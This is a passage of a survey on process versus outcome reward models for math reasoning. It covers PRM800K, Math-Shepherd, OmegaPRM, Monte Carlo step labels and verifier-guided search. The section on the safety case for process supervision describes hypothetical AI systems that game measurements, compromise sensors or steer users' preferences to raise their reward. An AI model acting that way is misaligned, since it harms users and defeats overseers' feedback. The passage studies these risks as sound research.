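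These results did not clearly carry over to harder problems. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which the models had not trained on, most answers were wrong with every method. The generator trained on human solutions had an error rate of 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

### An outcome verifier that agreed with the step labels

The two verifiers were similar partly because the ORM's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels, the only labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues compared its prediction after each step with both kinds of label and found 85% agreement with the step labels and 77% with the final-answer labels.

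This is partly expected. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and then a wrong one. After the second step, the human label is "correct", but the final-answer label is "incorrect" because the solution will fail. The ORM can't predict the later error from the first two steps, so if it predicts "correct", its prediction matches the human label rather than the final-answer label it was trained on.

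That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held for the last step, which has no steps after it. There the two labels differ only if the solution reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. The ORM's predictions were closer to the human label, so it tended to reject such solutions, even though they were labelled correct in its training data. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for the network than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. This would also explain why choosing solutions with the ORM reduced trace error, which is measured only on solutions with right answers.

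They warned that the finding might depend on the subject. In grade-school arithmetic, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, so a verifier that learns to spot bad steps will predict quite well whether the final answer is correct. The comparison was also small, covering 162 solutions and 913 steps.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) later found the same pattern on harder problems, taken from the MATH competition dataset. It compared an ORM and a PRM built on Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, and the ORM's verdicts agreed more with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels. This is weaker evidence that the ORM recognised sound reasoning, because its verdicts were compared with another model's instead of with human labels.

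### The safety case for judging the process

Before anyone ran these comparisons, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of the research organisation Ought had argued on safety grounds for supervising the process, in *Supervise process, not outcomes*. Uesato commented on a draft. Stuhlmüller and Byun took their examples from engineering. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

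They gave two reasons to build AI systems that people can trust in the same way. For many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. Where outcomes are available, a system may learn to game the measurement, because any measured outcome is a stand-in for what people want. It could be easier for a sufficiently capable system to compromise the sensors than to do the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun were not sure that the systems they favored would prevail, noting that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on outcomes had replaced more structured ones.

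*Thoughts on process based supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea through the writer Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano. A January 2025 update to the post gives the idea a newer name, MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

Uesato and colleagues developed the point about gaming into an argument about tampering, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. They imagine an assistant that deals with the same users again and again. If training rewards total user satisfaction, the assistant can do well by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Now suppose that an evaluator rates each action separately. In symbols, let $u_k$ be the satisfaction that users report after action $k$, and let $r_t$ be the evaluator's rating of action $t$ itself. Then action $t$ earns

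$$\sum_{k \geq t} u_k \;\text{ under outcome feedback}, \qquad r_t \;\text{ under process feedback}.$$

An action that changes users' later preferences raises many terms of the sum on the left but leaves $r_t$ unchanged. Training therefore creates no incentive to seek out such actions, though an evaluator could still approve of one for other reasons.

Uesato and colleagues argue that the alternative of keeping outcome feedback and penalising tampering works only when people can detect the tampering. They add that it may fix the obvious cases but leave subtler ones. For example, it is hard to tell whether a system has shifted its users' preferences.

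They also argued that process feedback favours reasoning that people can follow, since evaluators can only approve of steps that make sense to them. The drawback is that evaluators need to understand the task. For example, developers can train a system that lays out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of its designs, but they need an expert in chip layout to judge each placement decision.

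The researchers acknowledged that these arguments went beyond their experiments, which tested whether different kinds of feedback lead to wrong answers or to wrong reasoning behind right answers. A GSM8K solution has no user to influence and no sensor to corrupt, so the experiments could not test the tampering argument. They gave only weak evidence on understandable reasoning. When a generator that had learned from human solutions was trained further on its own solutions that reached the right answer, final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2% and trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase well within the noise.

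Outcome feedback is also well suited to mathematics, because flawed steps usually lead to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expected a bigger difference between step-by-step and outcome feedback in areas where bad behaviour can improve the measured result. A written trace may not match the computation inside the network, so checking every step of the text doesn't verify how the model reached its answer.

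### 800,000 labels on competition problems

In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They used MATH, whose competition problems are far harder than those in GSM8K, and built their main models from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences. They first fine-tuned it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained the generator on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, to teach it to put each step on a new line.

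People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion, and let the researchers decide later how to treat them. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To have enough problems for training, the researchers moved 4,500 from the MATH test set into the training set and kept the other 500 for testing. These 500 became a widely used test called MATH-500.

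The labels stop at the first incorrect step, partly to simplify the comparison with outcome labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, that everything is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Stopping there also limits the labelers' work. When there is no answer to look up, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so marking it takes little extra effort.

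Choosing between solutions requires one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the PRM's probability that step $i$ is correct. If a solution's three steps get 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, its score is about 0.09, so one bad step sinks it however good the others are.

Stopping the labels at the first mistake suits this formula because the PRM is then trained only on steps whose predecessors were acceptable. It learns the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, and by the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying also lowers the scores of long solutions. If the PRM gives every step 0.97, a five-step solution scores 0.86 and a fifteen-step one 0.63, even though no step looks suspicious.

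Taking the lowest step probability as the score avoids this penalty, and Lightman and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the product. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* compares seven rules for combining step scores. The product generally did well in weighted voting, and the minimum did well in best-of-N. Using only the last step's score, as with an ORM, worked poorly for PRMs trained on PRM800K, perhaps because their training included no labels for steps that follow a mistake.

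The PRM did clearly better than the alternatives. The researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and these are the percentages of problems solved when each method chose among all of them:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM, best-of-1860 | 78.2 |
| ORM, best-of-1860 | 72.4 |
| Majority voting over 1,860 | 69.6 |

The PRM outperformed the ORM by 29 problems out of 500. It was ahead at every sample size, and its lead grew as the number of samples increased. Adding a weighted vote to the PRM did not noticeably improve its results.

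### Separating the label from the data

The two verifiers were also trained on different solutions, so those numbers alone don't show that step labels are better. For the ORM, the team sampled 100 solutions per problem at random, which gave it a training set about ten times as large as the PRM's. For PRM800K, they picked solutions that were likely to fool the current PRM, and most of these solutions had wrong answers. An ORM trained only on PRM800K would have seen far too few correct solutions. Adding the PRM800K solutions to the random samples did not improve the ORM.

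The ORM's training data also included lucky solutions, which reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and were labelled correct. A person carefully labelling whole solutions would have rejected them, so it is debatable whether the harm they did should count against outcome supervision itself.

To separate these influences with human labels, the researchers would have had to pay for several more datasets. They used their large PRM as a stand-in for the annotators instead, and trained much smaller models, whose initial training had used about 200 times less computation than GPT-4's. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

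- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake;
- the large PRM's verdict on the solution as a whole;
- a check of the final answer.

The small verifiers then chose among 500 solutions. Those trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data, outperforming even those trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions. That comparison is the cleanest because both groups trained on the same solutions, labeled by the same PRM, and differed only in whether the labels showed where the mistake was. Lightman and colleagues regard it as the more relevant comparison for subjects where right answers seldom come from wrong reasoning, though they leave the choice of comparison to the reader.

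One weakness of the design is that the large PRM makes mistakes, and a small PRM may learn more easily from another PRM's labels than from human labels. But the final test was whether the chosen solutions had the right answers, and the large PRM was not used to check those answers.

The researchers used the same arrangement to test active learning, which means choosing the examples to label instead of taking them at random. A verifier learns more from a wrong solution that it rates highly than from an obviously wrong one, because it must have misjudged at least one step. To find such solutions, the researchers trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then filled 80% of each training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring remaining solutions, whether their answers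 were right or wrong.

They estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines that actively choosing which solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labeling random solutions. Results for the largest actively chosen set fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because picking 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 leaves less room to be selective.

They also tried retraining the selecting model as new labels came in, as they had done while collecting PRM800K. Retraining was unstable for reasons they could not find, and the results were no better. The experiment supports picking convincing mistakes to label, but it doesn't show that the repeated retraining used for PRM800K helped.

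### New exams and the alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams cover calculus, chemistry and physics at introductory university level, and AMC10 and AMC12 are competitions for high-school students. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
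|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including two in subjects that its training problems did not cover. The ORM did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting comes from the competition problems. But the samples are small, and the gap between the PRM and the ORM in calculus is eight questions.

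OpenAI's announcement *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the work as good news for safety. An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and it tends to discourage adoption. Since the PRM also solved more problems, OpenAI said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, but that nobody knew how far this would hold elsewhere.

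The experiments support the claim about performance better than the claim about safety. OpenAI wrote that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but in these experiments the researchers deliberately did not train the generator on the PRM's scores. They also graded the solutions the PRM chose only by their final answers and did not repeat the trace-error measurement of Uesato and colleagues, so their results don't establish how often those solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

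### Why the two comparisons disagreed

Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and answer labels gave about the same final-answer accuracy, while Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels. Lightman's team used harder problems, a stronger base model and about 80 times as many step labels. The number of labels is probably the most important difference. In the paper's small-scale experiment, a small number of step labels gave similar results to a large number of answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. The advantage appeared as the number of step labels grew.

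The problems matter because their solutions differ in length. A GSM8K solution takes a few lines of arithmetic, and an ORM can apparently learn to recognise a bad line without being told which one it is. A single label on a long competition solution reveals much less about where the mistake is. The number of solutions sampled may also have contributed. Uesato and colleagues chose among 96, and in the later work the PRM's lead widened as the number increased.

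However, harder problems and human step labels are not enough to give PRMs a large advantage over ORMs. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained both kinds of verifier from Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, using the easier part of PRM800K, and tested them on MATH. The PRMs and ORMs performed about the same, with the PRMs slightly ahead on the hard problems. Verifiers trained on both kinds of label did significantly better than either. The small gap between PRMs and ORMs suggests that the large advantage at OpenAI depended partly on the base model, or on the labelled solutions coming from the same generator whose solutions the verifier later judged.

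It is also unclear how far the advantage of PRMs over ORMs extends beyond mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that the usual assumption that PRMs do better is based mainly on results in mathematics and closely related subjects. Its own comparison across 14 domains contradicts that assumption.

### The price of a label

PRM800K was public, so other researchers could train on it without paying for labels, but extending it required skilled annotators. Labeling steps in competition mathematics requires following the argument closely enough to find its first flaw, and every new subject needs people who know it. Uesato and colleagues had used a single dataset partly because recruiting qualified annotators was expensive. Even OpenAI could not afford to test its own choices about data collection with human labels, so it used a model to label the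 steps instead.

Human labels can also become less useful when the generator changes, because a PRM learns the kinds of mistake that appear in its training solutions, and a different model may make different ones. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) gives this as one reason why PRM800K, with its solutions from GPT-4, worked less well for open models from the Llama family than labels that a program had made from those models' own solutions. The other reason was quantity, since the automatic dataset was four times as large and cheaper to make. In May 2023, seven months before *Math-Shepherd* appeared, Lightman and colleagues had written that there was no simple way to automate process supervision.

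## 2023–2024: Step labels produced by sampling instead of people

*Math-Shepherd*, published in December 2023, replaced the human labeller with a language model called a completer. To label a step, the completer takes the solution up to and including that step and finishes it several times. A program checks the final answers against the answer key, and the step counts as good if the completions reach the known answer. Each completion is called a rollout, and a label computed from rollouts is called a Monte Carlo label, after the usual name for estimation by random sampling.

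The label comes in two versions. If $N$ rollouts from a step end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, then

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

Suppose the completer continues from "3 × 12 = 36" in Maya's problem three times and gets 7, 7 and 9. The two 7s are right, so the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 2/3. If only one answer were right, the hard label would still be 1, but the soft label would be 1/3.

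Rollouts directly estimate the chance of success from a given point in a solution, which verifiers trained on final answers have to infer. Running rollouts at every step takes a lot of computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that eight rollouts per step for a ten-step solution add up to 80 for a single training example.

### Results with eight rollouts per step

*Math-Shepherd* sampled 15 solutions to each training problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and removed duplicates. The 7-billion-parameter Llemma model then wrote eight rollouts from every step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The researchers trained the PRM on hard labels, so it could be an ordinary language model that predicts one of two special words after each step. A solution's score was its lowest step score.

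These are the percentages of problems solved when each method chose among 256 solutions:

| Generator | Problems | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Llemma 34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Llemma 34B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

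The PRM beat the ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH-500. This fits the earlier results with human labels, where step labels added little on short arithmetic problems and more on competition problems. Both models learned from the same pool of solutions, unlike the models in the main comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. However, the PRM's labels took far more computation, which could have produced many more training solutions for the ORM.

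The researchers also used the PRM to train Mistral-7B, an open model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PRM provided a reward at the end of each step instead of only at the end of the solution. Mistral-7B's accuracy with a single answer per problem rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With the ORM's rewards, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards account for roughly two points of the gain on each set.

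After this training, selecting solutions with a PRM no longer beat majority voting on MATH-500. The PRM had led by 37.3% to 35.1% before the training, but voting led by 42.3% to 41.1% afterwards. The researchers thought their original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved generator. In a separate test, small verifiers also did worse than majority voting when they judged solutions from a much larger generator.

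### More rollouts can make a hard label worse

*Math-Shepherd* checked its automatic labels against 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. With Llama 2 70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Li and colleagues' 2022 program, which looks for matching results in successful solutions, was 75% accurate on the same steps. The accuracy of the hard labels fell with more than four rollouts.

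The formula for the hard label explains why. If a rollout from a step succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$P(y_{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the step has a 34% chance of being marked correct under hard labelling with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. The soft label stays near 0.1 and becomes more precise as rollouts increase. In the hand-labelled sample, soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more rollouts, but the researchers found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels.

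Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, suggested that the choice of label type does matter, because it determines how to combine the step scores. They had independently developed the same labelling method, which they called Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). Using soft labels, they found that scoring a solution by its highest step score worked much better than using its lowest.

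A solution's lowest soft label can be misleading, even though one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has soft labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, rising as less work remains. Its lowest label is 0.3, although it contains no mistake. Soft labels tend to understate how good a valid step is, so a rule that depends on the lowest one penalises solutions for the completer's failures. Hard labels tend to overstate how good a step is. They would all be 1 here, but a wrong solution also gets a 1 for any step from which at least one rollout succeeded, so its highest label is weak evidence that the solution is correct.

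Wang and colleagues tested all four combinations on GSM8K. With a Mistral-7B model already trained on mathematics, soft labels scored 80.3% with the highest step score and 77.8% with the lowest, while hard labels scored 78.1% and 79.2%. The pattern was the same with the two other models they tried, and soft labels with the highest step score did best on all three.

The MiPS researchers also trained the ORM on extra solutions, which partly answers the objection about cost. With versions of Google's PaLM 2, the MiPS verifier beat the ORM by 0.67 points on GSM8K and 4.16 on MATH. But both did worse than a plain majority vote on MATH, possibly because the verifier was a smaller model than the generator.

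The method also works for tasks without numerical answers, as long as a program can check the result. Wang and colleagues applied it to MBPP, a set of beginner programming tasks, treating each line of code as a step and running hidden tests on the finished program. The gain over the ORM was 0.92 points. The verifiers could also score solutions from other models. One trained on solutions from the smaller PaLM 2 raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 72.5% to 89.1%, compared with 88.0% for an ORM. Scores for early steps were the least useful, since it is hard to estimate from a first line whether the whole solution will work, and including them often lowered accuracy.

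### Finding the first mistake by binary search

Both methods ran rollouts from every step. But *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a program, like the human labellers before it, only needs to find the first mistake.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, did this with binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible positions. They called the system OmegaPRM. Consider an eight-step solution with a wrong answer, whose first mistake is at step 7, and allow eight rollouts per check:

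1. The completer continues from the end of step 4. Some rollouts succeed, so the mistake comes later.
2. It continues from the end of step 6. Some succeed again, so the mistake is at step 7 or 8.
3. It continues from the end of step 7. None succeed, so step 7 is the first mistake.

Three checks take 24 rollouts, while checking all eight steps would take 64. In general, a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per check needs about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of $kM$. This saving reduces reliability, because each check decides which half to search next. If step 4 is valid but all eight rollouts from it fail, the search moves to the first half and incorrectly identifies an earlier step as the error.

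OmegaPRM also reuses rollouts. Suppose that six of the eight rollouts from step 4 succeed and two fail. Each failure is a complete wrong solution whose first four steps match the original's and have already passed a check, so the system can run a new binary search on it, starting from step 4. The new searches produce more rollouts, and the solutions form a tree whose branches share their early steps. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to choose its moves.

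With many stored rollouts, the system needs a rule for which to search next. Lightman and colleagues had picked convincing wrong solutions for their labellers, and Luo and colleagues looked for something similar, wrong answers that follow a promising beginning. For a rollout $r$ from a partial solution $s$, they computed

$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1 - \text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L},$$

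where $\text{MC}(s)$ is the share of rollouts from $s$ that succeed and $\text{len}(r)$ is the rollout's length in tokens. They set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 250-token wrong rollout from a point where seven of eight rollouts succeed gets about 0.87. One of the same length from a point where only one in eight succeeds gets about 0.52. The second factor slightly lowers the priority of long rollouts. The system adds a bonus for partial solutions that it has seldom visited, so that it doesn't spend all its effort on one branch.

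With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 200,000 training examples by checking every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, then kept a random 1.5 million of the 15 million. Binary search accounts for only a fourfold saving, because they aimed to split each solution into 16 pieces, which takes 4 checks to search instead of 16. The rest of the 75-fold difference presumably comes largely from reusing rollouts. The pieces were stretches of text of similar length, since the researchers suspected that a PRM doesn't need steps divided at meaningful points.

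They reported that the system raised Gemini Pro, a Google model that they had trained further on mathematics, from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500. Most of that gain came from voting. These are the percentages of problems solved, with 64 solutions per problem in every row but the first:

| Method | Gemini Pro, MATH-500 | Gemma 2 27B, MATH-500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
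| Single answer | 51 | 42.3 | 86.4 | 74.0 |
| Majority voting | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Vote weighted by PRM, *Math-Shepherd* labels | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Vote weighted by PRM, PRM800K labels | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Vote weighted by PRM, OmegaPRM labels | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

For Gemini Pro on MATH-500, majority voting contributes about 16 points of the 18-point gain, and the process reward model (PRM) adds 2.2, or 11 problems out of 500. For Gemma 2, Google's open model, voting contributes 12.4 points and the PRM 3.5. On GSM8K, the PRM adds 0.9 points for Gemini Pro and 1.6 for Gemma 2.

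The OmegaPRM labels were the best in every column. *Math-Shepherd* had found its own labels more useful than PRM800K, partly because PRM800K's solutions came from a different generator. But in this comparison the two sets performed about equally with Gemma 2 on MATH-500, and PRM800K was slightly ahead in the other three columns. Luo and colleagues also made step-by-step labels with their own Gemini model, but on MATH-500 those added nothing to Gemini Pro's vote, so labelling solutions from the right generator was evidently not enough.

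### What the labels measure

Like the step scores of an answer-trained verifier, a Monte Carlo label measures how likely the completer is to finish correctly, not whether the step is valid. A PRM trained on such labels in effect learns to be what *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a value model. Xie, Xu and colleagues write in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) that these labels depend on which model continues from the step, although the step's correctness should not.

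A wrong step can get a good label if the completer repairs the error. Xie and colleagues describe a solution that must find the prime factors of 10101. It correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A completer that tries a few more divisions can notice the mistake and still reach the right answer, which raises the label of the wrong step. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored the step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 when the researchers removed rollouts that repaired errors from the labelling evidence before training.

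The opposite error is labeling a valid step as a mistake because the completer can't continue from it. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi et al., 2025) lists a step that proposes using the Euclidean algorithm to find the greatest common factor of 1001 and 2431. This standard method gives the answer, 143, after three divisions, but the estimated success rate from that step was only 0.18. If that is the true rate, eight rollouts would all fail about one time in five ($0.82^8 \approx 0.20$), and the step would get a hard label of incorrect.

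The more common error depends on how the completer's ability compares with the problem's difficulty. Ding and colleagues observe that a strong model on an easy problem may recover from almost any mistake, while a weak model on an olympiad problem may fail from any starting point. Luo and colleagues had tried to avoid both extremes by attempting each training problem 32 times and dropping those that their model always or never solved. *Math-Shepherd* found that completers did noticeably worse when their training data left out the problems being labelled, so good labels may require a model that has already seen those problems.

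A stricter threshold for hard labels, say three successes out of eight before a step counts as correct, can exclude some repaired steps, but it also rejects more valid steps on hard problems. Monte Carlo labels have become the standard training data for PRMs that handle images as well as text. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that raising the threshold in this setting can make the verifier worse.

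Sampling also does not solve the problem of lucky answers. After candidate 5 in Maya's problem has written "4 + 3 = 7", a rollout only has to report 7, so the last step gets a label of 1. Ding and colleagues say that their method cannot handle such errors because it assumes that every step of a solution with the right answer is correct. Researchers later found that Monte Carlo labels often disagree with human ones.

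### Spending rollouts where they are needed

Later work tried to make the labels cheaper and more accurate without going back to human labellers. Ma and colleagues varied the number of rollouts. If all of the first few rollouts from a step fail, more of them will probably add little, but an even split leaves the success rate in doubt. They measured the doubt by half the width of a confidence interval,

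$$\delta = \frac{z}{1 + z^2/n}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of rollouts, $\hat p$ is the share that succeeded, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. After 16 rollouts, $\delta$ is 0.22 if half succeeded and 0.10 if none did.

The system starts with six rollouts from each step and sorts them into three groups by length and the model's confidence. It then adds rollouts to whichever group is most uncertain, up to a total of 32. Steps with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

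The resulting PRM usually did better than one trained on PRM800K from the same family of base models. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated four solutions per problem, it solved 59.9% of MATH-500 with the new PRM and 56.6% with the PRM800K one. However, Ma and colleagues report drawing their training problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K, so this test was not independent. With the same generator, the lead was smaller on two sets of olympiad-level problems, at 1.6 and 0.4 points.

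Ding and colleagues chose more carefully which solutions to label. They measured how often the completer solves each problem from scratch, and ran rollouts only on wrong solutions to problems it usually gets right. They accepted solutions to these problems that reached the right answer as correct without further checks. Completers can often recover from a mistake for a step or two after it occurs, so they gave soft labels to the two steps before the first apparent error instead of marking them "correct". Each soft label is the success rate of rollouts from that step divided by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. If the completer solves a problem 80% of the time and succeeds in 60% of rollouts from a step, the label is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This division makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable.

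They decided against tree search because each move in a tree depends on the results of earlier ones, which makes it hard to run many at once. They also found that plain rollouts gave comparable results. Using completers with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they labelled 197,000 solutions in under two days on one machine with eight GPUs. When choosing among eight solutions, the resulting PRM averaged 70.1% over four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 69.3% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 68.7% for majority voting.

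Xie and colleagues targeted the wrong steps that the completer had repaired. They used a second language model to judge whether each successful rollout had reached the answer by correcting the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. This did not help with valid steps that the completer could not continue from, so they also retrained the PRM in several rounds. In each round, they replaced a label with the PRM's own score if the two differed by more than a set amount, assuming that most of the remaining labels were right and that a strong disagreement indicated a bad one.

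Both changes helped. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions per problem, a PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels averaged 71.5% over four problem sets, below the 72.7% the generator scored with a single answer. Removing repaired rollouts raised the PRM's average to 74.7%, and retraining raised it to 75.9%, almost the same as the 75.8% from majority voting over the same number of solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, the improved PRM scored 65.4%, below the 66.3% from majority voting.

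## 2024–2025: Step scores that measure progress and guide search

By the autumn of 2024, researchers could produce step labels in bulk, but PRMs trained on them were not helping generators learn much. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rewarding Progress* that automatically trained PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2 points, especially as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised "serious doubts over their utility". This matches the *Math-Shepherd* results, in which step rewards beat outcome rewards by about two points.

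A PRM can score an unfinished solution, which an ORM is not built to do. Several groups therefore used PRMs to guide the generator as it wrote, and this led them to ask what a step score should measure.

### Searching step by step

Best-of-N spends as much on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on a good one. Beam search drops the bad one early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it as follows:

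1. The generator samples $N$ candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores each one.
3. The system keeps the $N/M$ candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The generator samples $M$ next steps from each survivor, which makes $N$ candidates again.

With $N = 16$ and $M = 4$, the system keeps four partial solutions each round. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or it reaches 40 rounds, then takes a verifier-weighted vote.

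Snell and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH-500. They first used a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N selection easily led to wrong solutions that the PRM overrated, probably because the solutions in that dataset came from GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2. They then trained the PRM on Monte Carlo labels from their own generator instead.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell behind. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* later reported the same pattern. Snell and colleagues think the search was exploiting the PRM's mistakes. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

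They also tried lookahead search, which lets the generator continue each candidate for up to $k$ more steps before the PRM scores it. This should make the scores more accurate because the PRM sees more of the solution. But each candidate takes $k + 1$ times as much compute, and with equal compute, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods.

The results differed greatly between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. They argue that on easy problems the generator already produces right answers and the PRM mostly recognises them, so more search mainly amplifies the PRM's quirks.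 On harder problems the generator seldom reaches the right answer unaided, so even imperfect guidance helps.

Choosing the search method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the generator and the PRM. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

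### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Beam search compares steps that continue different partial solutions, and Setlur and colleagues argued that the usual PRM scores are badly suited to this. Let $s$ be a state, meaning the problem and the steps written so far, and let $a$ be a possible next step. If the generator finishes the solution, define

$$V(s) = P(\text{right answer} \mid s), \qquad Q(s,a) = P(\text{right answer} \mid s, a),$$

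$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

$V$ is the value of the state, and $Q$ is the chance of success after the step, which a Monte Carlo label estimates. The difference $A$, called the advantage, measures the progress made by the step.

In their example, the search holds two partial solutions and has room to keep two. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, yet ranking by $Q$ keeps the first and drops the second. The table fills in invented chances that fit the example:

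| Candidate step | Chance before | Chance after ($Q$) | Progress ($A$) | $Q + A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, continuing solution X | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| Step 2, continuing solution X | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Step 3, continuing solution Y | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |

Ranking by $Q$ keeps steps 1 and 2, so the search drops solution Y just after it has improved. Step 2 is kept only because solution X was already promising. Ranking by $Q + A$ keeps steps 1 and 3, so the search continues with two different approaches. The problem arises only because the search can't keep every step.

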